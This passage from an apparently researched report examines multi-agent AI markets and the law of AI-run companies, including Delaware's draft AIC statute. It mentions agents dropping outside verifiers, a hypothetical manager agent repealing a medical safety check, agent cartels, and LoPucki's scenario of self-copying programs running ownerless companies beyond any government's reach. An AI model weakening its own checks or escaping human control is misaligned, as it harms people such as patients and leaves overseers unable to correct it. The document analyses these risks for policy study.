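Qi and colleagues tested the system without the auction only on financial research questions, where each agent had one of four tools. The average score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, and the best run from 65.0% to 58.5%. The test had 20 questions, so the drop in the average is equivalent to less than one question. Creating new agents seems to have helped much more than auctioning each step. The average fell to 26.0% when the system stopped creating corrected versions of failed agents, and to 33.5% when it stopped creating variations on successful ones.

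*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives further evidence that auctions can save money. Its market of cheap agents achieved 82% of the accuracy gain from replacing a single cheap agent with a stronger model. The agents cost about a twentieth as much to run as the stronger model, or about a tenth including the model that assesses the market. For a company like Wren, whose largest bill may be for computing, that saving could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

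Language models do worse than people in markets designed for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic economic experiments with language models in place of human subjects, using a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when the prices meet. Human traders in these experiments tend to settle near the price that balances supply and demand. The models reached that price more slowly or not at all, and so missed more of the possible gains from trade. Their behaviour also varied a good deal between model families and between buyers and sellers. This fits the finding that Economy of Minds worked better when the language model did not choose its own bids.

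To check whether a generalist would take over, Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the financial research group. It multiplied for a few tasks, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists increased in number. Its instructions had filled up with general cautions, while each specialist's had become more precise about one kind of work. Cartels are a harder problem because payments between members cancel out, so bankruptcy threatens the members only if the cartel as a whole loses money to outsiders. Qi and colleagues accept that a cartel that breaks even could survive and might become a monopoly.

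Agents in a market can also stop using verifiers. An early physics problem took ten steps, and a verifier checked the work three times. A later problem about purifying proteins took three steps without a verifier, and the answer got full marks. Verifiers were available, but none activated because the executor's instructions had come to include many of the same checks. This is efficient when the executor is reliable. In a business where a rare mistake can injure someone, an owner might prefer to pay for an outside check even when it looks unnecessary.

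### Denying agents information so they can check one another

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) describes his Perseverance Composition Engine, which writes documents and requires every draft to be checked against its sources. It mainly uses three agents. The Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with those sources and sends it back if it finds an unsupported claim. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which cannot see the sources and scores the text out of 100. If the score is below 85, the draft goes back to the Composer.

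The Critic works without the sources because a reader who already knows the evidence may not notice when the text fails to explain it. In a human firm, a manager would have to tell the reviewer not to look at the sources and trust them to comply. Waites gives the Critic no function for opening the files, so the restriction holds whatever the Critic's instructions say, unless someone changes the system.

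Across 474 projects, the Corroborator examined 733 documents and judged 52% "fabricated", meaning that at least one claim lacked support. About 69% of the projects were completed, at an average cost of $0.29 each. In the 98 projects with full scores, quality rose by about 25 points between the first and last drafts.

In the first of two cases that Waites describes in detail, the system was writing about its own features, and the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row. One draft said that agents "routinely" used certain records, but the evidence showed them doing so only once, when a user told them to. The Corroborator was right to object, and later drafts passed after Waites's team improved the documentation without changing the system.

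The second case was an impossible assignment. The Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research, but its only source was a list of search results with titles, names and snippets. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. Its second draft, which pointed out the problem and asked for clarification, also failed. The third was an honest list of the titles, and the Critic gave it 28. The Composer then refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives in its fourth draft, which scored 85. The fifth draft, a new version of the refusal, scored 92. Nobody had instructed the Composer to refuse, but the two checks together had left honest refusal as the only way to get a good score.

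These cases show that the separation can work as intended, but not how often it does or whether it beats a simpler design. Waites did not compare the system with one agent doing the same tasks. He takes the nearly even split between "fabricated" and "substantiated" as a sign of genuine quality control, but a coin toss would produce the same split. Only a comparison with expert human judgements could show how many verdicts were right. Scores also improve partly because the procedure sends drafts back until they reach 85.

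Waites acknowledges several other limits. All the agents came from one family of models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, so they may share blind spots. A person supervised the work throughout. The system also drafted the paper about itself, and while working on the impossible assignment it had access to theories about how institutions encourage honest refusal. An earlier case without those theories followed a similar course, but a single case gives only limited support.

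### Do human institutions make good models?

Waites copied his checks from auditing and peer review. Törnberg draws on the same tradition more systematically, including research on how communities manage shared resources and how scientists correct one another. He derives seven principles for groups of AI agents and illustrates them with scientific publishing:

1. Agents that benefit from a shared service should contribute to it. The operator of a research agent could earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them on submitting its own.
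2. Agents with authority over others should record their reasons, and those they rule against should have an independent appeal.
3. Jobs that need different kinds of judgement should be separate. Whether a finding is sound is one question, and how much attention it deserves is another.
4. Reviewers should be independent. They should come from different operators and preferably different model families, and record their views before they see anyone else's.
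5. The institution should reward agents for finding errors, and corrections should carry through to any later work that relied on the mistake.
6. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and leave agents free to choose their methods.
7. Designers should test rules by experiment, watch for unintended effects, and revise the rules under human oversight.

Waites's system does well on the third principle but badly on the fourth, because its Composer, Corroborator and Critic are related models. Economy of Minds has the same weakness. Its agents share a single model, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent agents.

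Törnberg warns that the principles can backfire. Review credits may produce many quick, empty reviews, and judges promoted for good performance may entrench themselves. He therefore proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, then comparing what they achieve and whether they stay within their mandate. Such comparisons are much easier with agents than with people, whose countries and firms differ in many ways besides their rules. He also built and runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that applies five of the seven principles and has a public log of its decisions and rules that software can read. He gives no results from it yet, so the principles remain sensible hypotheses.

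Gurney and Morstatter think that starting from human institutions is too narrow. Economists have studied many markets and firms, but all of them were built for people. A normal service contract assumes that the supplier who has the skill also does the work, answers for mistakes and receives the money. That makes sense for people, who cannot copy their skills and remain the same person from year to year. With software, a designer can separate all four, as their simulation of three ways to treat a copied agent showed.

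One proposal is a chart that describes any institution by the answers to a fixed set of questions, which include what positions exist, who has which rights and duties, how goods or tasks are allocated, who knows what, which facts persist over time, and which outside institutions recognise the arrangement. Familiar institutions often differ in only one or two answers. A gift becomes barter when each side's transfer depends on the other's, and barter becomes a sale when the parties use a common unit of value. A sealed-bid auction differs from an open one mainly in what the bidders know. Designers can look for new institutions among the combinations of answers that no human institution uses.

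One candidate for a form of organisation new to AI is the family of copies in Gurney and Morstatter's simulation. The copies shared a duty, and any one of them could fulfil it for all by doing the work. Gurney and Morstatter searched the literature on licensing, agency, corporate succession and group commitments and did not find a complete human equivalent. The arrangement may not be useful, though, because if none of the copies has any money, the customer is no better off than with one penniless supplier.

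The chart may also be too human, since its questions come from institutions that people have already named. Gurney and Morstatter also acknowledge that a careful search might keep returning to familiar forms, which would suggest that contracts and companies work for reasons beyond human limitations. A company that has to deal with human customers now benefits from using familiar forms because courts and suppliers already understand them.

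### Who writes the rules?

People wrote the rules in all these systems, and their choices had large effects. When Qi and colleagues raised the rent tenfold in the maths test, the best score fell from 57.0% to 47.0%. Cutting the reward to a fifth lowered the score to 44.0%, and quadrupling the reward lowered it to 47.0%. The researchers had no stake in which agents survived, but the owner of a commercial platform would, because higher rent brings the platform more income as well as bankrupting more tenants.

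The next step may be to let agents help improve their own rules. John reports that Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the researchers behind Economy of Minds, is interested in "institutions of minds", in which agents would evaluate how their rules are working and propose new ones. There is a good case for this, because agents encounter failures that a designer did not expect, and they could test a new rule on thousands of tasks before anyone adopted it.

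But if agents can adopt rules as well as propose them, they can repeal even a rule that the software prevents them from breaking. Suppose Wren's software refuses to deliver any medical manual without a checker's approval. The manager, under pressure from a cheaper rival, changes the rule to exempt manuals under twenty pages and then delivers an unchecked eighteen-page manual. The software blocks neither step, because each is valid when the manager takes it. Voting would not solve the problem if an agent can create copies of itself that also vote. And agents that are already rich could vote for a higher rent, which would drive out newcomers before they could earn anything.

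Törnberg's answer relies on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules, rules for making collective decisions, and constitutional rules about who has authority. Agents could have wide freedom over everyday matters while people keep control of the constitutional rules. In Wren's case, the manager might decide how many translators to invite for each job, but only Ines could lift the medical check.

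That would stop the manager, but it might not stop Ines, who also saves money on every check that Wren skips. Törnberg says the people in charge must answer to those affected by their decisions. Patients who depend on the manual have no vote in Wren and will probably never hear of it, so their protection has to come from outside the company's software.

Controlling the written rules is also not enough if agents develop their own customs. The agents in OpenAI's tests worked out shared conventions and a division of labour, even though nobody had given them permission to change anything. People who supervise a group of agents therefore need to compare the agents' behaviour with the written rules.

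Even perfect internal rules bind only those who take part. Wren's software could delete its manager, divide the remaining coins and record every debt as settled, but the injured patient could still go to court.

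## Can an AI organisation exist under company law as it stands?

An AI organisation can already operate through an ordinary company that a person owns, as Wren Translations does. It is less clear whether the owner, Ines, could leave and let the software carry on as the company. Two American law professors, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, think existing law probably allows this, though Bayern considers it a useful extension of company law and LoPucki a threat to humanity.

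### Where the law expects a person

LoPucki (2018) pointed out in *Algorithmic Entities* that a Delaware corporation does not need directors, because the statute lets its founding document replace the board with something else. Bayern had taken Delaware's requirement that directors be human to rule out a corporation with no people in it. To test his own reading, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document puts another company, BA 230 LLC, in charge instead of a board. Delaware accepted the filing and an annual tax report that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing.

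The test shows that the registry would not stop such a company, but a court could still find something wrong with it. It also shows that one company can manage another, but someone or something still has to make the managing company's decisions.

The paperwork also requires people, but they need not control the company. A Delaware corporation has an agent who accepts legal documents for it and forwards them to a human "communications contact". Neither has to know who owns the company. Where the law requires directors, a company can hire nominees who follow instructions. These directors may be breaking their duty to act in the company's interests, but LoPucki reports that the practice is common and that the busiest nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

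Banks are a bigger obstacle. LoPucki cites an experiment by the political scientist J.C. Sharman, who asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for him without certified proof of his identity. Seventeen agreed. He obtained a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention him, and an account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The bank saw only a scan of his driving licence, with an out-of-date address. That check was lax, but the licence belonged to a real person, and the experiment dates from 2011 or earlier. An AI organisation that obeys the law still needs someone to let it use their name at least once. In the business trials of 2026, Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts.

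### A company without members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a legal form for software that earns and holds its own money. He starts from the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps. Ines could apply them to Wren like this:

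1. She registers Wren as an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which Wren does whatever the manager program decides.
3. She transfers the servers, and any rights she has in the software, to Wren.
4. She withdraws, which leaves Wren with no members.

Wren is still the legal person, and the operating agreement makes the program's decisions count as Wren's. The program could be quite simple, such as one that holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. But if Wren were sued and the program could not hire a lawyer, Wren would lose by default, so Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start.

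The first and third steps are routine. The second might fail because nobody can tell in advance what the program will decide, so a court could find the agreement too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the drafter can make this one as precise as necessary. Most of the argument has been about the fourth step.

### Would the company have to dissolve?

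The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that an LLC with no members cannot last. As Bayern recounts the objection, New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so one that loses its last member no longer fits the definition. Other state laws describe LLCs as managed by members or by managers, which seems to assume that there are some. Scherer also thinks judges would find a memberless LLC absurd and refuse to allow it, whatever the wording of the law.

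Bayern answers that definitions do not override a statute's working rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC that has no members yet and sets no standard deadline for finding one. These are good replies to the claim that a memberless company is legally impossible, but weaker evidence that one can last indefinitely. Lawyers use most memberless companies as "shelf" companies, which they register in advance and keep until a client needs one. Bayern accepts that this differs from a company run permanently by software.

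Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change this rule, because it is not on the act's list of rules that such agreements cannot change. If he is right, Ines could write an agreement under which the LLC never dissolves for lack of members. His reading fits the text, but a judge who disliked the result could say that the drafters meant to allow a longer search for a new member, not a company that never looks for one.

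His fallback argument is that a dissolved company still exists while someone winds it up, which can take years, and that software might do the winding up. That is true but would not help Wren much, because a company being wound up is supposed to be finishing its business, and taking new translation orders would invite a challenge.

Bayern also doubts that a case would reach a judge early enough for dissolution to look sensible. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours find out who the owner is. Nobody has lost anything, it is hard to see what claim the neighbours would have, and cancelling the sale would be unfair to somebody. But this example is very favourable to his argument. If the first case involved a patient hurt by one of Wren's manuals, the victim would have a strong claim and the judge would have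 good reason to ask who was behind the company.

Ines can avoid the 90-day problem by using two companies. She sets up Wren and a second LLC, ties both to the program, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the rule about memberless companies never applies. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies, but he accepts that this two-company arrangement would work. In traditional corporations, rules against a subsidiary voting its parent's shares hinder circular ownership, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule. Britain and Switzerland prohibit circular ownership, though LoPucki thinks an ownership chain running through several countries could hide it.

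Bayern's other workaround keeps the members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty have promised in advance to vote no, so at most 980 can vote yes. This seems more fragile than the pair of companies. Any member can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, and although courts rarely agree, having 1,000 members makes a request more likely. The program would be safer with a few committed supporters who had to act unanimously.

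The simplest version of Bayern's route is doubtful, but the route's most prominent opponent supports the two-company version. The argument has taken place in law reviews, and no court decision backs either version.

### Why LoPucki thinks such companies are dangerous

LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes the company's decisions without human participation and the program's creator can no longer change it. Software can already steal data and demand a ransom, but it cannot easily spend the money in the legitimate economy. It needs an identity to rent an office, open an account or sue a customer. Using a false human identity is a crime, and the deception may be discovered at any time. A company provides a lawful identity, and it can send a different person to each meeting without arousing suspicion.

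Bayern's reply is that a program can do all this today with one willing human partner. If the partner leaves every decision to the software, the result looks the same from outside. LoPucki gives three reasons why removing the person still matters:

- **Ruthlessness.** Nearly every human controller would refuse to do some things, and a program may have no such limits.
- **Deterrence.** The police can threaten a person with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure too. A program risks only the resources it has put into the plan.
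- **Copying.** A program can form more companies and put copies of itself in charge of them, so closing one does not stop the others.

The argument about copying is the strongest, because it does not depend on the program's character. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning such companies. A program with a company in each could expect one to survive on average. But if the ten decisions are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten adopt the ban, and that chance would be higher if governments copied one another's laws.

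The first reason looks less certain than it did in 2018, when LoPucki assumed that such programs would have no sympathy unless someone programmed it in. Current models learn from human writing and are trained in how to behave, though their conduct in the business trials and simulations was mixed. Arbel and colleagues' plan to control agents through property raises the same dispute over whether a program would fear losing its company's assets.

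LoPucki also expected that software could soon earn enough to cover its costs, but the businesses of 2026 lost money. Until that changes, an ownerless company needs a founder willing to fund it with no right to a return. He suggests several motives, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and a wish to escape blame for what the program does. A founder with the last motive could give the program a broad goal, such as making money, and then surrender control, leaving prosecutors unable to prove that he intended any particular crime.

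### Competition for company fees

Even if a legislature agreed with LoPucki and banned these companies, he thinks the ban would achieve little, because most of the world follows three principles. A business can incorporate anywhere, wherever its offices are. It can then trade almost anywhere else. The law of the place where it was formed still governs who may own and manage it, a rule American lawyers call the internal affairs doctrine. In Centros, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners were avoiding Danish minimum capital rules.

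Governments also earn money from registering companies. Corporate fees and taxes brought in 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. A government that adds conditions may lose companies to one that does not. Even an existing company can move by forming a new company elsewhere, transferring its assets and dissolving. LoPucki concludes that this competition makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate the control of companies by algorithms. He adds that companies controlled this way might resist new rules, since American corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on elections.

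Bayern also came to think that such companies would be hard to prevent. LoPucki quotes his earlier view that legislatures could "easily amend" their LLC laws if they disliked the idea. In a later post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) argued that one permissive jurisdiction is enough, and that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies. He said again that they would be very hard to stop in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021).

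The argument is convincing for any single state that relies on its own company law, but weaker for governments in general, because the company's property has to be somewhere. LoPucki himself notes that a government can seize assets within its borders and set conditions that foreign companies must meet before they trade there. Wren could register on a distant island, but some regulator could still reach its bank account, its rented processors and its hospital customers. Governments mostly choose not to use this power against foreign companies, but they could start to after a serious accident.

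His own remedies include banning algorithmic control, making every company reveal the people who ultimately own it, and tracing money across borders in real time. A bill to require ownership disclosure had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and he cited an estimate that its 2016 version had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a version in 2021, which suggests that reform is less hopeless than he thought. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from disclosure, which is much closer to what he predicted.

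### What DAOs have taught

Blockchain-based DAOs have already tested how the law treats an organisation with nobody obviously in charge. Wyoming began registering them as companies in 2021. According to Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), a law firm's guide, a DAO LLC is an LLC whose founding document states that it is a DAO, and ordinary LLC law applies where the special rules don't cover something. As passed, the statute allowed an algorithm to manage the company if the smart contracts could be updated. Bayern called the Wyoming law and a similar one in Vermont almost a safe harbour for his techniques.

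When a company has no members left, the ordinary Wyoming rules that Dilendorf describes give the last member, or that person's representative, 90 days to name a replacement. A founder who wanted to leave for good would still have to draft terms that avoid that rule or use a second company.

The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO statute in 2022. This small Pacific state now offers a new type of company to the whole world, as LoPucki's account of competition would predict.

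DAOs that did not register have had a harder time. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO for running an unlawful trading platform. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the court let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. The court held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without a company. Nobody defended the DAO, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $640,000. The regulator had also argued that people who voted with the DAO's tokens were members and personally liable for its debts.

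In the Lido case, a man who had lost money on a DAO's tokens sued the DAO and several investment firms that held them. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the DAO could be a general partnership. The law can recognise such a partnership whenever people run a business together for profit, even if they never meant to form one, and general partners are personally liable for the business's debts. The judge let the claims proceed against three firms that had allegedly helped to govern the DAO, and dismissed those against a fourth whose role was too limited. This early ruling did not decide whether anyone had to pay.

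If Ines and two friends ran Wren with a program and never registered it, the three of them could owe the injured patient the whole $600,000, which is a strong reason to register. The cases also suggest that when an organisation seems to have nobody in it, judges will look for the people who funded or steered it. They do not show that a judge would ignore a properly registered LLC, because no company statute protected either DAO.

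### Bans on AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws declaring that an AI system can never be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four such laws as of September 1, 2026, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and similar bills in 12 states since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but it had become law in April, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

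Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March. It does not seem to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. Kentucky may be next, as *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill there.

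The bans on legal personhood for AI have little immediate effect, because no AI system is currently a legal person. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising one in future. None of them expires or requires a review as the science develops, which is their main fault according to The Regulatory Review. A lawsuit challenges Utah's ban on the ground that it violates the separation of powers.

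None of this takes away anything Wren uses, because Wren is a company. Idaho's ban does not revoke the legal status of corporations and other business entities that the state recognised before July 2022 (*Idaho Legislation*). AI Frontiers notes that the four laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation.

In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of a Tennessee law mentioned robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. But the law only excludes AI, algorithms and machines from the meaning of "person". That could prevent anyone from formally appointing a program as a company's manager where another statute requires the manager to be a person. Bayern's route doesn't need an appointment, though, because the operating agreement gives effect to the program's decisions and the other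 company in the pair can be the member.

The bans also do not address the worry behind many of them, that businesses will blame their software for accidents. The sponsor of Oklahoma's ban wanted to stop companies shifting accidents "onto the AI". But limited liability already caps Ines's loss, so she does not need her software to be a legal person to avoid paying the patient.

Bills in Ohio and Missouri would go further. The Ohio bill would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It was still in a House committee in April 2026. The Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contains a similar rule.

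Under the Ohio bill, Ines could not name the program as Wren's manager. She could name herself and approve whatever the program proposed, which would at least give the patient's lawyers a human manager to question. Or she could register Wren in another state. Ohio's wording covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", but the state where a company was formed usually decides who may manage it. If Delaware passed its draft law on companies managed by AI agents, an Ohio court might have to choose between enforcing Ohio's ban and accepting a manager that Delaware had approved.

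## What would a law written for AI-run companies require, from formation to dissolution?

Delaware's draft law would let an AI agent manage a company openly, but only as a temporary test approved by a state committee. The company would need a cash reserve and an owner able to switch the agent off. The draft has strict rules on who can take part and how much money they need, but much weaker ones on what happens to claims, records and copies of the software after a company closes.

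The draft combines a regulatory sandbox with a company law for AICs. In a regulatory sandbox, a government lets selected firms try something new under lighter rules and closer supervision. The company law looks designed to last. An AIC has "perpetual duration", for example, and the state cancels one that has not paid its tax for three years. Yet the whole act expires 36 months after it passes unless the legislature extends it.

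### From a resolution to a draft

The proposal grew out of a joint resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed on July 23, 2025. The resolution directed Delaware's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for AI agents (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). The commission was supposed to draft a law by January 2026 (Delaware Governor's Office, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). In December 2025, a subcommittee was still preparing to turn its ideas into legislation (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The proposal's text is dated June 2, 2026.

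John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the law's main drafter. Spotlight Delaware reports that it is unclear whether any large company or lobbying group asked for the law. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Meyer had replied, "On it!" Delaware also has a financial interest, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so even 10,000 of them would add only about half a percent to that sum.

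Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning AI-run businesses would fail and push them offshore, while a recognised legal form gives courts a definite party to hold liable for damages. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads a public-private partnership on AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits AICs.

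The bill was still an unintroduced draft on November 19, 2026, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), and the June text was still current. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. In October, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Meyer for documents about the bill, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

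### Getting permission

Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the applicant must be an organisation formed in Delaware, and it becomes the AIC's owner. Ines, the owner of the invented Wren Translations, therefore cannot apply in her own name, so she sets up Wren Holdings, an ordinary Delaware LLC, to own Wren. The company-law half of the draft is inconsistent with this rule because it allows a human owner.

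The application must explain how the business would benefit the public and what risks it creates for customers and outsiders, such as the patients who depend on a translated manual. Holdings must disclose criminal convictions, court judgments and regulatory action against itself or its key staff. It needs separate plans for closing at the end of the test, closing early by choice, and closing on the state's orders. It must also prove that both it and Wren have enough capital, and swear that it can terminate the agent.

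The committee has ten voting members. Four serve because of their jobs: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State appoints the other two. Approval takes six votes. The committee must judge whether the applicant understands its own innovation and has an adequate plan to test, monitor and terminate it while protecting customers if it fails.

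It normally has 30 days to decide, with one extension of up to 30 more days, or up to 60 if the applicant agrees. That is enough time to read a plan but not to learn much about how an agent behaves. The draft does not require anyone to test the agent before admission, though the lies and spam in the business trials suggest that testing would be worthwhile.

Holdings can ask for exemptions from particular Delaware rules and licences. The agency that enforces a rule can veto any exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply, and customers can still sue for damages. Nobody seems to know which exemptions applicants would want. "We'll find out when people apply," Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware.

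A translation business needs few licences, so Wren would gain little from exemptions. Zeberkiewicz describes the main incentive as the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. But Ines can already get limited liability from an ordinary LLC, and the draft does not forbid her from letting software make its decisions. In return for the fee, the reserve and the supervision, she would get clear legal recognition of her AI manager and a firmer liability shield. Cautious owners might accept those terms, but reckless ones would probably use an ordinary LLC, so good results from the sandbox could reflect the owners who volunteered more than AI-run companies in general.

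An admitted company must finish its test within 24 months of receiving its registration number. The sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, so only companies that register in the first six months could use the full 24 months.

### Forming the company

To form Wren, Holdings files a short certificate with the company's name, its owner, its registered office and agent, its purpose, and a statement that an AI agent manages it. The name must include "AIC" or "Artificial Intelligence Company". The registered agent, who accepts legal papers for Wren, must have a staffed office in Delaware and serve more than 50 ordinary companies. The second requirement would stop someone from setting up a registered agent that serves only AICs and vanishes with them.

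An AIC has exactly one owner, which cannot be another AIC. If it loses that owner, it dissolves at once, and its operating agreement cannot change this. These rules block both of Bayern's main routes to a company with no human owner. But the ban on AICs owning AICs covers only direct ownership, so Wren could own an ordinary LLC that owned another AIC. The draft also does not require a person to control Holdings, so an LLC already run by software could apply to own an AIC. The committee could reject either arrangement if it noticed, but the application form does not require applicants to disclose who ultimately owns them.

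An AIC may do any lawful business except banking. The drafters relied on the committee to keep AICs out of dangerous industries, rather than listing forbidden ones. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", then added that he did not think a company would do it.

An AIC must register a "reasonably detailed" purpose, while ordinary American companies often register one as broad as "any lawful activity". If Wren's purpose is translating product manuals for business customers and its manager starts drafting legal contracts, the Attorney General can ask a court to close Wren. Holdings can amend the purpose with a simple filing, but the amendment would not widen the committee's approval, and activity outside the approved application is also a ground for closure.

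The operating agreement has to summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". Holdings can change the agent freely as long as the summary remains correct, so a vague summary leaves more room for changes. This matters because models with similar names can behave very differently, as the two versions of Grok did in the vending simulation. Unless the committee made the choice of agent a condition of approval, Holdings might be able to replace the agent the committee had considered with one it had never heard of.

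### How much money is enough?

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which has five parts. It must:

- be able to continue as a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business;
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
- have total assets greater than its total liabilities plus a minimum amount of capital;
- have cash, or investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equal to that minimum.

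The first three parts call for judgement, while the last two are arithmetic:

*total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital*

*cash and cash equivalents ≥ minimum capital*

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft contains no figure. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Wren has liabilities of $250,000, mostly customer deposits and unpaid computing bills. Its assets must then exceed $350,000, including at least $100,000 in cash.

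| Wren's total assets | Of which cash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $360,000 | $120,000 | Passes both calculations |
| $400,000 | $60,000 | Fails, with too little cash |
| $340,000 | $200,000 | Fails, with too few assets |

The cash rule is useful because a company can report large assets that are only invoices nobody will pay. Money in an account that Wren has pledged as security for a loan does not count. A minimum of $100,000, far more than Ines's original $20,000, would exclude many small founders, who might then choose an ordinary LLC with no reserve.

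Liabilities include contingent ones, which Wren will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. When the injured patient claims $600,000, Wren might count the whole claim and need more than $950,000 in assets. Or it might estimate a one-in-five chance of losing, count $120,000, and need more than $470,000. The draft does not specify a method. The manager would probably make the initial estimate, and it would have a reason to choose a low one, since a company that fails the test cannot pay profits to its owner.

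Even a modest reserve would help the patient considerably. If Wren has just over $350,000 when it closes and owes its other creditors $250,000, creditors of equal rank get about 41 cents on the dollar. The patient therefore receives roughly $247,000, compared with at most $6,000 in the original example. This assumes Wren's assets sell for the value recorded in its accounts. The patient could get more if a court enforced the owner's separate duty to keep the company adequately capitalised.

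The applicant must also prove that it has adequate capital, but the definition of adequate capital describes only an AIC. If the same test applies to Holdings, it would probably need its own $100,000 in cash, because its stake in Wren isn't cash. The draft also doesn't require Holdings to keep that money after the committee admits it.

### Running the company and warning its customers

Wren's manager runs the business and can bind the company. The manager must document "any action" in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. A person could not realistically record every action, but software can write a log as it works. The log would show what the agent did, but it would explain why only if the agent chose to record its reasons.

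The definition of an AI agent covers software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention", which creates a problem for careful owners. If Ines checked every medical manual before delivery, someone could argue that the software was no longer an AI agent and that Wren therefore had no manager. A court might well reject the argument, but a law meant to encourage safe testing should not leave an owner unsure whether she may check the work.

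If Wren loses its manager, Holdings must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, "only the member", here Holdings, may bring an action to enforce an AIC's rights, although Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend cases. The manager could invoice a hospital for a finished manual, but if the hospital refused to pay, Holdings would have to decide whether to sue.

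Before dealing with a customer or supplier, Wren must disclose:

- who owns it, how to contact the owner, and its registration number;
- that the law authorises the test and gives the company and its owner liability protections;
- that Delaware does not endorse the business;
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner;
- where to complain;
- that any dispute over the deal will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court.

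The list does not include a plain statement that an AI runs the company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that counterparties would know they were dealing with an autonomous entity, but a supplier who had never seen the letters "AIC" might not. The omission could matter, because some of Luna's suppliers did not know they were dealing with one. The committee can require extra warnings, so it could fix this by requiring one more sentence.

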